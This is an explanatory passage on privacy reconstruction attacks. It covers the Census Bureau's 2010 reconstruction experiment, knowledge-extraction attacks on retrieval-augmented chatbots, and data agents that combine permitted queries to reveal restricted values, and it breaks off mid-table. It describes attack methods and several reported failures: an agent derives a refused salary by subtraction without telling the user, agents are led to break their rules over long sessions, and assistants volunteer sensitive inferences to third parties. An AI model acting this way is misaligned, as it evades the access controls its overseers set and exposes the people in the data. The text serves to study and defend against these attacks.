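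*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) reports that the Bureau's first results confirmed matches for 16.85% of the population using commercial lists. The Bureau also simulated an attacker with near-perfect outside knowledge by taking names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, and the share rose to 58%. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) quotes Abowd calling the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". The final figures from Abowd and colleagues are higher.

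| Attacker's information | Confirmed, early figures | Confirmed, revised figures | Share of revised matches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lists | 52 million (17%) | 68 million (22%) | 41% |
| Accurate information from the census | 179 million (58%) | 209 million (68%) | 78% |

The percentages in the middle columns are shares of the whole population. Abowd and colleagues divide instead by the number of usable records on the attacker's list, which gives 23.9% and 75.5% for the revised figures. By any of these measures, an attacker who relied on the commercial lists would have been wrong more often than right.

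### How many matches would chance produce?

The most influential criticism was that the Bureau had no control group. Ruggles and Van Riper built 10,000 imaginary blocks and filled them with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from national figures. They then drew new combinations of age and sex, and 52.6% of these matched someone on the imaginary block. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity of their block is correct 77.8% of the time, so random ages and sexes plus that rule should match on all four traits in 40.9% of cases. The Bureau's reconstruction had matched 46.48% at that point.

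They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, where there are fewer people to distinguish, while chance matches are more likely in large blocks.

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, applied a similar idea to race and ethnicity alone. Guessing that each person belongs to the majority group on their block works well. Francis called this a "simple inference non-attack" and argued that the Bureau intends people to be able to learn which group is the majority. In a 2021 study of electoral districts, Kenny and colleagues had argued that even the Bureau's new protections did not prevent accurate predictions of a person's race and ethnicity. If so, such predictions were a poor reason for adopting those protections.

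Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, that each assigns different identities to the records, and that another reconstruction would refute the one the Bureau had picked.

Calculating how far solutions can differ largely resolves Muralidhar's objection. In the blocks that hold 97 million people, only one solution exists when ages are sorted into the 38 groups, and elsewhere the alternatives differ by a limited amount. Most adults' exact ages remain uncertain, so many reconstructions do exist if those that differ only in birth year are counted separately.

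Abowd and colleagues also found a flaw in Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation. It allowed several random combinations to match the same imaginary person, which inflated the match rate, whereas the Bureau's method removed each person after one match. But Abowd and colleagues accepted the main point about national averages. With the commercial lists, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 45.9% of the matches, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction.

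### Residents who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues reply that an attacker breaches confidentiality only by learning something about a person that the tables would not have revealed without that person's own response. In the 2020 census, for example, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white. Anyone can infer that a given resident is probably white, but this is not a breach, because the inference would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the form.

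A block might have ten residents, nine white and one Asian. Without the Asian resident's form, the tables would show nine white people, and any guess based on the neighbours would get the tenth person's race wrong. If an attacker gets it right, the information must have come from that person's form. The useful test is therefore how accurately an attacker guesses the race of people who differ from the majority on their block.

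Abowd and colleagues narrowed this further to people who lived in a block with only one solution and were the only person there of their sex and age group. The success rates below are for the attacker with accurate outside information.

| Method | Everyone | Unusual residents in fully determined blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.6% | 2.5% |
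| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The reconstruction and the guesses perform similarly in the first column, as the critics had found. In the second column, the reconstruction is almost always right and the guesses are nearly always wrong. That gap is hard to explain by chance. It is also a response to Kenny and colleagues, whose predictions of race mix what can be learned from a person's neighbours with what can be learned from the person's own form.

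But the 95% counts only people for whom the attacker found a matching record. The group contains 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population. The attacker found a match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. The rest had no match in the swapped file, so swapping did protect more than a quarter of the people most at risk. The success rate with the commercial lists was also about 95%, but Abowd and colleagues calculated it only for people whom the lists placed on the correct block. Only 37% of the usable commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. An attacker with those lists would do worse because they couldn't tell which addresses were out of date. The result applies best to someone who already knows the target, such as a neighbour, landlord or employer.

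### Ranking the reconstructed records

An attacker doesn't need to rebuild every record if they can tell which ones are right. Dick, Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022; journal version 2023). Their program starts from a random set of records and adjusts it until its statistics come as close as possible to the published ones. Because the starting point and some later steps are random, each run gives a different set. They ran it many times and ranked each distinct record by how often it appeared.

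If each run were a fair draw from all the datasets that fit the statistics, a record that turned up in most runs would probably be in the real data too. Dick and colleagues couldn't show that their runs are fair draws, so the evidence for the ranking is empirical. Using an ordinary desktop computer, they tested it on artificial records that the Bureau had released while developing its system for 2020, and nearly all of the top-ranked records were in the data.

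The researchers compared the attack with several controls, each of which drew random records from a population that the attacker might already know about, ranging from the whole country down to a single block. When the attack started from random records, it found more true records than every control except the most detailed. When it started from the same population as a control, it beat that control in every case, including the block. The published statistics must therefore have added information that knowledge of the neighbourhood did not provide.

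In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments with the original code and counted how many people shared each record. The records at the top of the ranking were the most common ones. If ten people share a record, an attacker has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking out a particular one of them. The ranking did not find the unique records, which could identify someone and made up about 10% of the block data. The program also invented between four and 48 times as many distinct records as the data contained, so a rare record in its output was almost never real.

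In a later article, Dick and colleagues replied that having identical records doesn't always protect people. If an attacker knows that two men have the same age, race and education, and their records are identical, the attacker can learn the citizenship and income of both without deciding which record belongs to whom. This is correct in principle and is a gap in the argument about crowds, but Sánchez and colleagues objected that the example was invented, with no measurements to support it.

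Sánchez and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about the unusual residents. Their findings don't apply to the blocks with only one solution, because Abowd and colleagues identified those by calculation rather than by counting how often a record appeared.

### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree more about the arithmetic than they seem to. Ruggles and Van Riper wrote that anyone can easily rearrange the main table of age, sex, race and ethnicity into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact ages, but they deny that this does harm.

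Researchers still disagree about the right comparison. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) applied its own baseline to the figures that the Bureau gave the court in 2021 and concluded that the attack had demonstrated no vulnerability. An average over the whole population is almost bound to give that result, since most people resemble their neighbours and guessing works well enough for them. The results for unusual residents seem the better test, because confidentiality is promised to each person.

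Researchers also disagree about whether anyone would bother with such an attack. In an online reply to a critic, Ruggles argued that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data is wrong. That reasonably describes the exact-age results, but the investigator could look only at the blocks with one solution. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks about little that is sensitive or hard to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race and ethnicity only as examples, and that similar attacks might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. They did not try to rebuild households, so their experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

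The sharpest disagreement is about the remedy. For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the counts. When Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data, the success rate for the unusual residents fell from 95% to about 22%, close to that of a proportional guess. Swapping half of all households left the rate above 76%. They also tried a version of the Bureau's 1980 rule, which withholds figures about small groups. It would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts, and it still would not have guaranteed protection, because people could recover the missing figures by subtraction unless the Bureau withheld others too.

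Noise also introduces errors. Sánchez and colleagues list blocks in the 2020 data with more households than people and blocks with residents but no adults. But Abowd and colleagues maintain that the data is accurate enough for drawing districts, the main legal purpose of the block counts.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise. The Bureau may now publish less detailed figures or none, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Abowd told NPR, the station's source, that the Bureau would have to completely redesign its plans for the 2030 districting data and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that by August, Bureau officials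 had conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish. However, less detailed tables give an attacker fewer equations to work with. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

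## How can a private document collection be rebuilt from ordinary questions?

A chatbot that answers questions from private documents puts some of their content into almost every answer, so someone who asks enough questions and keeps the answers can end up with much of the collection. Unlike the census attack, this method doesn't involve turning published counts into equations.

Suppose the company with twelve employees loads its contracts, emails and manuals into a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system and lets staff and a few outside contractors ask it anything. The company wants a contractor to get answers but not leave with a copy of the collection. Copying the collection would be bulk extraction, like the help-desk worker's, except that the contractor never opens a document and has to piece the text together from answers.

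### From documents to answers

To set up a RAG system, software splits the documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The company stores the vectors with the text.

When someone asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The retriever compares this vector with the stored ones and fetches the k closest passages. In published tests, k ranges from 2 to 20. A language model receives these passages along with the question and writes an answer.

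*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, reports that content can leak at every stage of the RAG process. The original files may sit in an unprotected shared folder, or a badly configured vector database may expose its passages. If another firm runs the language model, the fetched passages leave the company. The answer goes to the user, and questions and answers may stay in logs where other people can find them.

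Securing the stored files doesn't stop a contractor who can only ask questions, because the contractor works from the answers. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) presents a system that encrypts both text and vectors, with a proof that someone who steals the stored files can't read them. But the system has to decrypt the passages for an authorised user, so if the contractor is authorised, their questions work as before.

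### Coverage and fidelity

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe the attack as a series of rounds. In each round, the attacker asks a question, the retriever fetches passages, and the model writes an answer. The attacker then pools the answers from all the rounds. The target may be the whole collection or a part of it, such as everything about one supplier.

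The value of the pooled answers depends on coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of the collection's N passages that the retriever has fetched at least once:

coverage = |R¹ ∪ R² ∪ … ∪ Rᵀ| / N

Fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original. Researchers measure it by literal overlap, which checks for the same words in the same order, or by semantic similarity, which compares embeddings. If a contract requires "written notice of thirty days" and the chatbot answers that either side can leave after giving a month's warning in writing, the literal overlap is low and the semantic similarity is high. High similarity can also hide a serious mistake. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that sentences calling the same drug safe and unsafe score as close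 matches. It adds that answers mix the collection's content with the model's existing knowledge, so an attacker can't assume that a sentence came from the documents.

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that total leakage is roughly the product of how many different passages the questions reach and how often the model reveals their text, so even an attack that reaches most passages leaks little if the model rarely reveals them. In one test on emails from the energy company Enron, the same attack reached about 87% of the maximum number of different passages that 200 questions could have retrieved, whichever model wrote the answers. The attack leaked 72% of that maximum with Gemini-3-flash, which revealed text in response to 88.5% of the questions, but only 0.5% with Qwen-3-235B, which revealed text in response to 0.5% of them.

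### How many questions does it take?

A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose each question fetches k of the N passages at random. One question misses a given passage with probability 1 − k/N, and T independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)ᵀ. Since this is the same for every passage, the expected coverage is

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵀ

If the company has 10,000 passages and k is 5, the contractor needs about this many questions:

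| Coverage | Random retrieval | No passage ever fetched twice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,600 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 9,200 | 1,980 |

The last passages take many questions to recover because most of what the retriever fetches by then has already been recovered. At 90% coverage, each question brings in half a new passage on average. If the model reveals each fetched passage only half the time, the effective k is 2.5, and recovering 90% of the collection takes about 9,200 questions.

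At one question a minute, a person would need 77 hours, or about two working weeks, to ask 4,600 questions. A program could ask them overnight. Forty-six employees who each asked 100 questions during their normal work would together cover the same material, which does no harm unless someone collects the answers.

In practice, some passages lie close to many different questions and come up constantly, while others almost never come up. Researchers call this hubness, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that it grows with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Even before search systems used neural networks, researchers studied why some documents are systematically harder to retrieve than others, according to *With Argus Eyes* (2026).

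When questions are random, uneven fetching always lowers expected coverage, because it replaces fetches of unpopular passages, which would mostly have been new, with fetches of popular ones, which are mostly repeats. If half the company's passages receive 90% of the fetches, the contractor covers 68% of the collection after 4,600 questions instead of 90%, and needs about 16,100 questions to reach 90%.

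The effect can be much larger. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 passages, 6,980 questions and k = 10, for which the formula predicts that about half the passages would never appear. With one poor embedding method, 97.45% of them never appeared. This is an extreme case, and a company that relied on such a method for protection would have a chatbot that couldn't find most of its documents.

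Attackers can also reduce the number of questions by reading each answer and steering the next question away from material they have already recovered, which brings the total closer to the right-hand column of the table. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) recovered up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of questions, and needed up to 6.77 times fewer questions than earlier attacks to recover half of one. Many systems also let neighbouring passages overlap, which can reduce the number further because part of a passage that the retriever never fetches may leak through the next one.

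The contractor can reduce the number of questions most by seeking fewer passages. If only the 50 passages on one supplier matter, and every question fetches five of them, 22 questions are enough to collect 90%, which no sensible daily limit would prevent.

### Requests to repeat the sources

In most published attacks, each question has one part that steers the retriever towards new passages and another that tells the language model to repeat whatever it has received. Models that are better at following instructions tend to be worse at resisting this. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between a model's score on an instruction-following test and how often it leaked, although the Qwen result shows that individual models and attacks can differ greatly from this trend.

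Qi and colleagues ran six attacks on four collections: medical consultations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. Five use prompts that tell the model to repeat its sources, and one uses natural questions. The benchmark's retrieval score is the number of distinct passages fetched divided by the total fetched, including repeats. It measures efficiency but is easy to mistake for coverage. If 200 questions fetch five passages each and the score is 60%, the attacker has reached 600 passages, only 6% of a collection of 10,000.

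The last column of the table below shows the efficiency when the system discards any passage whose similarity to the question is below a threshold.

| How the attack chooses its questions | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences written by a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random fragments of words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Natural questions on the collection's subject | 24.5% | 31.3% |
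| Text that continues or departs from passages already taken | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Random points in the range of ordinary English | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Points far from passages already taken | 60.9% | 24.0% |

By the formula, 200 random fetches of five passages from a collection of 10,000 would score about 95%. All the attacks scored well below that, so in these tests uneven retrieval caused more repeats than the attackers' methods avoided. The most efficient attack worked well only when it used the same embedding model as the target, which an outsider may not know. The score for natural questions rose under the threshold, probably because discarding passages also reduces the score's denominator.

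Most of these attacks can be recognised by their instruction to repeat the sources. A common defence uses a second language model to reject questions that seem intended to extract documents. When Zhang and colleagues added such a filter to one system, leakage fell below 1% of the maximum for five of the six attacks tested and to 2% for the other. But Coşğun and colleagues still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the collection from systems that moderated both questions and answers. Filters therefore stop the cruder attacks but may not stop all of them.

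### Natural questions

A contractor might ask what the company usually agrees with its suppliers about late deliveries. The chatbot would fetch several contracts and summarise them, as the company intended. The contractor would then know something about the terms of those contracts, even though the question wasn't suspicious and the answer didn't copy any sentences.

Wang, Qu and colleagues automated this approach in *Silent Leaks* (2026, first released in 2025). Their program asked 256 natural questions of each of five collections, and its efficiency ranged from 58% to 87%. Literal overlap with the original passages was low, between 0.13 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, while semantic similarity was between 0.63 and 0.79. Input filters completely stopped three attacks that ask for the sources, but made almost no difference to the natural questions. Blocking answers that contained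 too much copied text also had little effect on them.

The introduction to *Silent Leaks* describes the attack as extracting over 91% of text chunks, which appears to refer to efficiency. The retriever in these tests passed four passages to the model for each question, so 256 questions could reach at most 1,024 passages. At 87% efficiency, that is about 890 of the 112,000 records in the medical dataset, or less than 1%. The same number of questions covered about half of the Pokémon collection, which has only 1,270 records. The formula predicts 55% for that collection, so it is a reasonable guide here. It predicts that covering 90% of the medical records would take about 64,000 questions.

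Other researchers got weaker results from the same attack. Qi and colleagues measured an average efficiency of 24.5%, although three of their four collections also appear in *Silent Leaks*. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack leaked between 1% and 31% of the maximum. They counted a leak only if an answer overlapped substantially with the wording of a passage, which penalizes paraphrased answers. But the questions also reached fewer distinct passages, a measure that doesn't depend on wording. The independent figures seem the better guide to what an attacker should expect on an unfamiliar system.

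The tests also gave different results for filters. Qi and colleagues confirmed that an intent filter fails against natural questions, but in the one system where Zhang and colleagues tried theirs, it cut leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues' framework treats every attack as a question plus an instruction to leak, which may have made their questions easier to recognise. Their filter may also have been stricter. A strict filter could block honest employees, who might ask the same things.

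A collection of paraphrased answers can be used to build a partial substitute for the original system. Wang and colleagues built a substitute chatbot from the answers to 512 questions about 1,000 Pokémon entries. It got 43% of multiple-choice questions right when the original system had input filters, and 41% when it had an output filter. Substitutes built from two older attacks scored 3% or less. But the original system scored over 90% in another test on Pokémon data, so the copy was well short of a full replacement.

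*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes natural questions from its definition of the problem because the text they recover is much less faithful to the original. That makes sense for a publisher whose novel is valuable for its wording, but less sense for the company's contracts, because a competitor can use the price and the notice period regardless of the wording. The usual scores are little help in judging this risk, since an answer can be semantically close to a contract and still have the price wrong.

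### Defences that check one question at a time

Some defences examine the passages a question retrieves rather than its wording. In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that an honest question usually matches several related records about equally well, while an attempt to extract personal information matches one record much better than the rest.

RAG-CT takes the similarity scores of the k best matches and converts them into weights p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1. It then calculates their normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

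H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

H is 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches 0 when one record has nearly all the weight. With three records, weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 give an entropy of 0.998, and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.36. RAG-CT also calculates the margin M, which is the gap between the two highest similarity scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It combines them into an anomaly score,

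A = α(1 − H) + βM

where α and β set the importance of each part. The system refuses the question if A reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on medical consultations with 100 questions per attack. Without a defence, 69% to 93% of the questions leaked at least one piece of personal information, such as a phone number. With RAG-CT, the figure was zero for two simple attacks and 3% to 8% for two that adapt their questions as they go. RAG-CT did better than the four other defences they tried, including rephrasing the question and summarising the passages.

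The RAG-CT defence removed most of the personal details but protected the collection as a whole less well. The strongest attack extracted 212 distinct passages containing private information from the undefended system. With RAG-CT, it still extracted between 50 and 67, depending on the language model, or about a quarter to a third as many.

A broad sweep could do even better, because it doesn't need to single out a record. The contractor's question about late deliveries would match several contracts about equally well, giving the high entropy and small margin that RAG-CT associates with honest questions. It also helps someone copy the collection efficiently, since it may return k new passages at once. But an employee who asks for Lindqvist's notice period has a good reason to match one record, and RAG-CT could wrongly flag the question as an attack.

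The similarity threshold in the benchmark has a related weakness. It works against strange questions that have little to do with the documents, but less well against natural questions, which are about the documents. Qi and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack but also hid passages that honest users needed.

Xie and colleagues plant meaningless markers in the fetched passages and stop the answer if a marker appears in it. The system also runs a second version of the request that should produce the marker, to detect attempts to suppress it. This can detect copying, but a normal summary wouldn't contain the markers and would pass. The researchers acknowledge that no single interaction reliably shows whether someone is trying to extract the collection, and that legitimate answers and leaks can look alike because both draw on the same passages.

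The first attempts to monitor whole series of questions, instead of each question alone, did poorly. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of questions. It caught nearly all of two older attacks, but only 3% of the natural-question attack when they allowed it to flag 1% of harmless cases.

Another option is to reveal less in each answer. Qi and colleagues tested an instruction to summarise the passages and include only what the question requires. On a set of Vietnamese medical records, it cut the literal overlap for one attack from 100% to about 4%. The attack still reached the same number of passages, so the defence reduced fidelity but not coverage. A more thorough method is to rewrite the entire collection in advance, so the chatbot has no original wording to copy. This worked better than summarising, but Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails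 would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Many companies could afford that, but the rewritten text has to preserve the facts that make the chatbot useful, and the contractor is after those same facts. Differentially private RAG, which limits what answers reveal about any one record, also loses some accuracy.

### Gaps in the research

Bodea and colleagues found that 56% of the papers in their review were mainly about attacks and 36% about defences. They found no experiments that tested several defences in sequence, although most designers would presumably want more than one. Very few researchers had tested a live system, and only 24% of the papers discussed practical matters such as computing requirements and delays. Most experiments used datasets built for other purposes, and hardly any considered more complex designs, such as systems where an AI agent decides what to look up.

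Their search ended in July 2025, and later work fills some of the gaps. Qi and colleagues measured the downside of rewriting, and Zhang and colleagues compared several system designs. A component that rewrites the user's question to improve retrieval also helped attackers reach more passages. A component that summarises the passages reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to the documents. Systems with more faithful answers generally leaked more, since an accurate answer has to include some of the source.

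Nearly all these tests still use public collections and a few hundred questions. That is enough to show whether an attack works on a given system, but not how long it could continue before someone noticed. The tests also don't show how much an attacker would learn from a real company's files, where a few passages may matter far more than the rest.

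## What changes when an AI agent plans the queries?

In the attacks described above, a person, or a program written for the purpose, chose the questions and combined the answers. A data agent can do both during an ordinary task. Suppose a manager at the company with twelve employees asks an agent for a table of salary costs by department. The database returns 257 for Engineering, 187 for Sales and 174 for Finance, but refuses to return the total for Legal because only one person works there. The agent then requests the company total, 701, subtracts the totals for the other three departments and enters 83 in the empty cell. The manager now has Lindqvist's salary without asking for it, and may never find out that the database refused a query.

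### Speed, memory and shared accounts

An agent can use the same subtraction as the analyst but try many more combinations than a person would. According to *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025), agents that don't know a database explore it with large numbers of tiny queries, each touching new columns or tables, and thousands may run at once. In the paper's example, an agent looking for delivery anomalies guesses that it can calculate delays by subtracting the expected arrival time from the actual one. It runs the query, and if the results vary too little to be useful, it tries another table.

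This work is legitimate, but it looks much like someone searching for a tracker. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that today's data systems cannot identify which queries belong to an agent's exploration. The paper focuses on wasted computing, but a security team that wants to limit queries has the same problem. A limit low enough to slow an attacker might stop a legitimate agent within seconds.

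An agent may also keep what it learns. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* proposes storing earlier findings so that agents don't have to query the same information again. This would also let an agent combine totals from separate sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that data saved for one user can resurface for another.

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session query results may crowd out the rules it received at the start. Wang and colleagues exploited this in *Data Agents Under Attack* by making a series of harmless requests before a forbidden one. The attack worked in up to 64% of attempts on open-source agents and 24% on Google's BigQuery, but never on Databricks, another commercial service.

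When a simple interface turns one question into one query, the user can read the query. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a more autonomous agent writes its own queries, retrieves more than it returns and combines results without anyone inspecting each step. Filtering only the final answer leaves the queries, the fetched rows and the saved notes unchecked.

Hiding a column may not be enough either. In a test for *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, an agent couldn't see the email addresses in a database but could search on them. It counted the rows that matched increasingly specific text and reported two matches for a partner's domain, then one each for two names. The paper calls this a modern version of the tracker problem. The automatic check recorded no failure. One judge considered the answer a disclosure of protected data, while another thought it revealed only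 that such data existed.

The shared service account that gives many agents overly broad access also hides who is asking, because the login belongs to the software rather than to a person. Suppose the analyst asks the agent for the company total and the finance manager asks it for the total without Legal. The database receives both queries from the same account, just as it would if the analyst had asked for both. Blocking the pair would obstruct a manager who has done nothing wrong, but allowing it would also let the analyst get both totals and subtract one from the other to find Legal's. To tell the two situations apart, the agent software has to carry each user's identity through every step, but Wang and colleagues found that such systems don't reliably do this.

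### Attacks on six data agents

Wang and colleagues tested four open-source data agents and the two commercial services, which they accessed in May 2026. They devised 14 attack techniques and prepared 25 test cases for each, with five variations on each of five databases. Two of the techniques were reconstruction attacks. In one, the user issues a series of permitted queries and combines the answers. In the other, the user gives the agent a single goal, and the agent plans the queries and combines the results.

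The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The last four rows come from a further test in which the researchers ran DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, with four different language models.

| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source agents (range) | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
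| DB-GPT with Gemini-3-flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Sonnet-4.6 | 16% | 8% |

Each technique had only 25 cases, so 4% is one success and 12% is three. The two commercial services together let through seven of 100 reconstruction attempts. Databricks blocked most attacks that tried to make the agent break its rules, and its agent often cited the policy it was following.

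An attack counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single response, so the percentages don't show how many complete records an attacker would recover. They also don't isolate the effect of combining answers, because both techniques could also exploit the shared account's excessive access. Low scores don't always mean good security. The open-source agent DataInterpreter, for example, often failed to connect its task to the database, so many attacks never reached the data.

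The agent-planned attack succeeded ten times in 25 with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only once or twice with each of the other models. The user-planned attack's successes fell less, from eleven to between four and eight. A likely reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that a model given the whole goal can recognise it as forbidden, whereas a user who issues the steps one at a time never has to state the goal. Newer models have superseded all four models, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. A more capable model may be better at recognising a forbidden goal, but also at combining answers.

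Wang and colleagues conclude that data agents need controls that track what they release over a whole session. *FactGate* (2026) proposes one such control, a disclosure ledger that counts all of an agent's subtasks against a single account, but it doesn't claim to prevent inference.

### Training a model to refuse

Another approach is to train the model that writes the queries to recognise when the combined answers would reveal restricted data. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for natural-language database interfaces, where a model turns a user's typed question into a query. The model receives the database structure, a protection rule in plain English, the earlier questions and queries, and the new question. It must either write the query or refuse.

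Liu and colleagues' main example is a table of students, with a rule that nobody may access the names or ID numbers of students with learning disabilities. Comparing a list of all students with a list of those without disabilities reveals the protected group, although neither list mentions a disability. They identified nine types of unsafe interaction. Two of them, asking for the protected data outright and telling the model to ignore its rules, need only one request. The accompanying table describes the other seven and shows how often three models judged them correctly. Llama3-8B is a small open model from Meta, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model.

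| Type | How the answers reveal protected data | Llama3-8B, untrained | Llama3-8B, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Removing a permitted group from the full list leaves the protected one | 52% | 96% | 92% |
| Boundary | Two ranges differ by a single record | 42% | 95% | 63% |
| Aggregation | Sums, counts and averages together determine one value | 53% | 80% | 50% |
| Extreme value | Two answers concern the same top- or bottom-ranked person | 63% | 97% | 93% |
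| Progressive targeting | One answer gives a harmless detail about the target, and another shows whom it fits | 32% | 96% | 96% |
| Enumeration | Many small checks cover the records one by one | 38% | 71% | 62% |
| Distraction | Unrelated questions separate the revealing ones | 53% | 64% | 42% |
| Harmless questions | None, so the model should answer | 57% | 84% | 91% |

Liu and colleagues used a language model to generate about 28,900 example interactions, with written reasoning about both safety and the query, and trained two small models on them. They then trained the models further by contrasting correct responses with flawed ones. Overall accuracy rose from 52.4% to 84.6% for Llama3-8B and from 69.1% to 81.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o scored 79.1% without special training. A simple rule that refused whenever a query in the conversation mentioned a protected column scored 60.2%.

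The trained Llama model still did worst on distraction and enumeration, where the relevant requests can be far apart or numerous. The test conversations averaged about two requests, while an agent can send hundreds. Most methods Liu and colleagues tested became less accurate as conversations grew longer, though their own was less affected.

The test cases came from the same automated process as the training data, although students checked them by hand. On SecureSQL, an earlier benchmark, the improvement was much smaller, from 54.9% to 64.4%. The training made Llama3-8B far more willing to answer harmless questions, raising its correct decisions on them from 44% to 79%. But it caught only 45% of direct requests for protected data, down from 74%, so a company that installed the trained model to block inferences might make direct requests more likely to succeed.

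Incorrect results also limited usefulness more than refusals did. In the new test, the trained Llama model attempted 84% of the harmless questions, but only 34% of them produced the right result from the database, compared with 27% for the untrained model.

### Conclusions drawn from several tools

Agents can also combine information from sources other than databases. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a personal assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. With no attacker involved, it infers that the user may be looking for a job at the competitor and includes this in a report to the user's manager,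 who needed only the expenses.

Qiao and colleagues define this risk for a conclusion S and a set of tool returns, which are the pieces of information that the agent's tools send back. S must be sensitive, no single return may be enough to support it, and some combination of two or more returns must support it. They then define the compositional tool depth as

CTD(S) = |E|

where E is the smallest set of returns that the agent needs both to complete the task and to infer S. If the manager's table of department costs requires a grand total, its depth is four. The agent needs the company total and the totals for the three larger departments to fill in the table, and the same four numbers reveal Lindqvist's salary.

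Under this definition, every return in E contains something the task requires. Restricting an agent to the tools it needs is usually good practice, but here the agent would still receive every piece of the sensitive conclusion. It has to complete the task without stating what the pieces imply.

A revised version of the study uses TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented cases, with 250 at each depth from two to five. The model reads a request and the descriptions of six tools, chooses which to call, receives their stored results and writes an answer. A case counts as a leak if the answer states or clearly implies S.

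On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leakage ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the share of answers that didn't leak, so it stays low unless both are high. With a completion rate of 98.0% and 11.4% of answers not leaking, it is 20.4.

Leakage rose with the number of returns combined, from 78.7% for two to 93.4% for five. This is surprising, since combining five pieces should be harder than combining two. Perhaps an answer that reports on five sources has more chances to include the revealing details. Removing the unnecessary tools or letting the model choose tools one at a time made little difference.

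Qiao and colleagues tried to reduce the leakage with three written instructions, which told the model to include only what the task required, to consider the recipient and purpose, and to follow privacy law and policy. They also tested the models with reasoning turned on, which made the models work through the problem before answering. Finally, they trained one model, Qwen3-32B, to complete tasks without the extra disclosure, using a method they called TOP-Align.

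| Test | Safeguard | Tasks completed | Cases leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, reasoning off | None | 97.8% | 89.4% |
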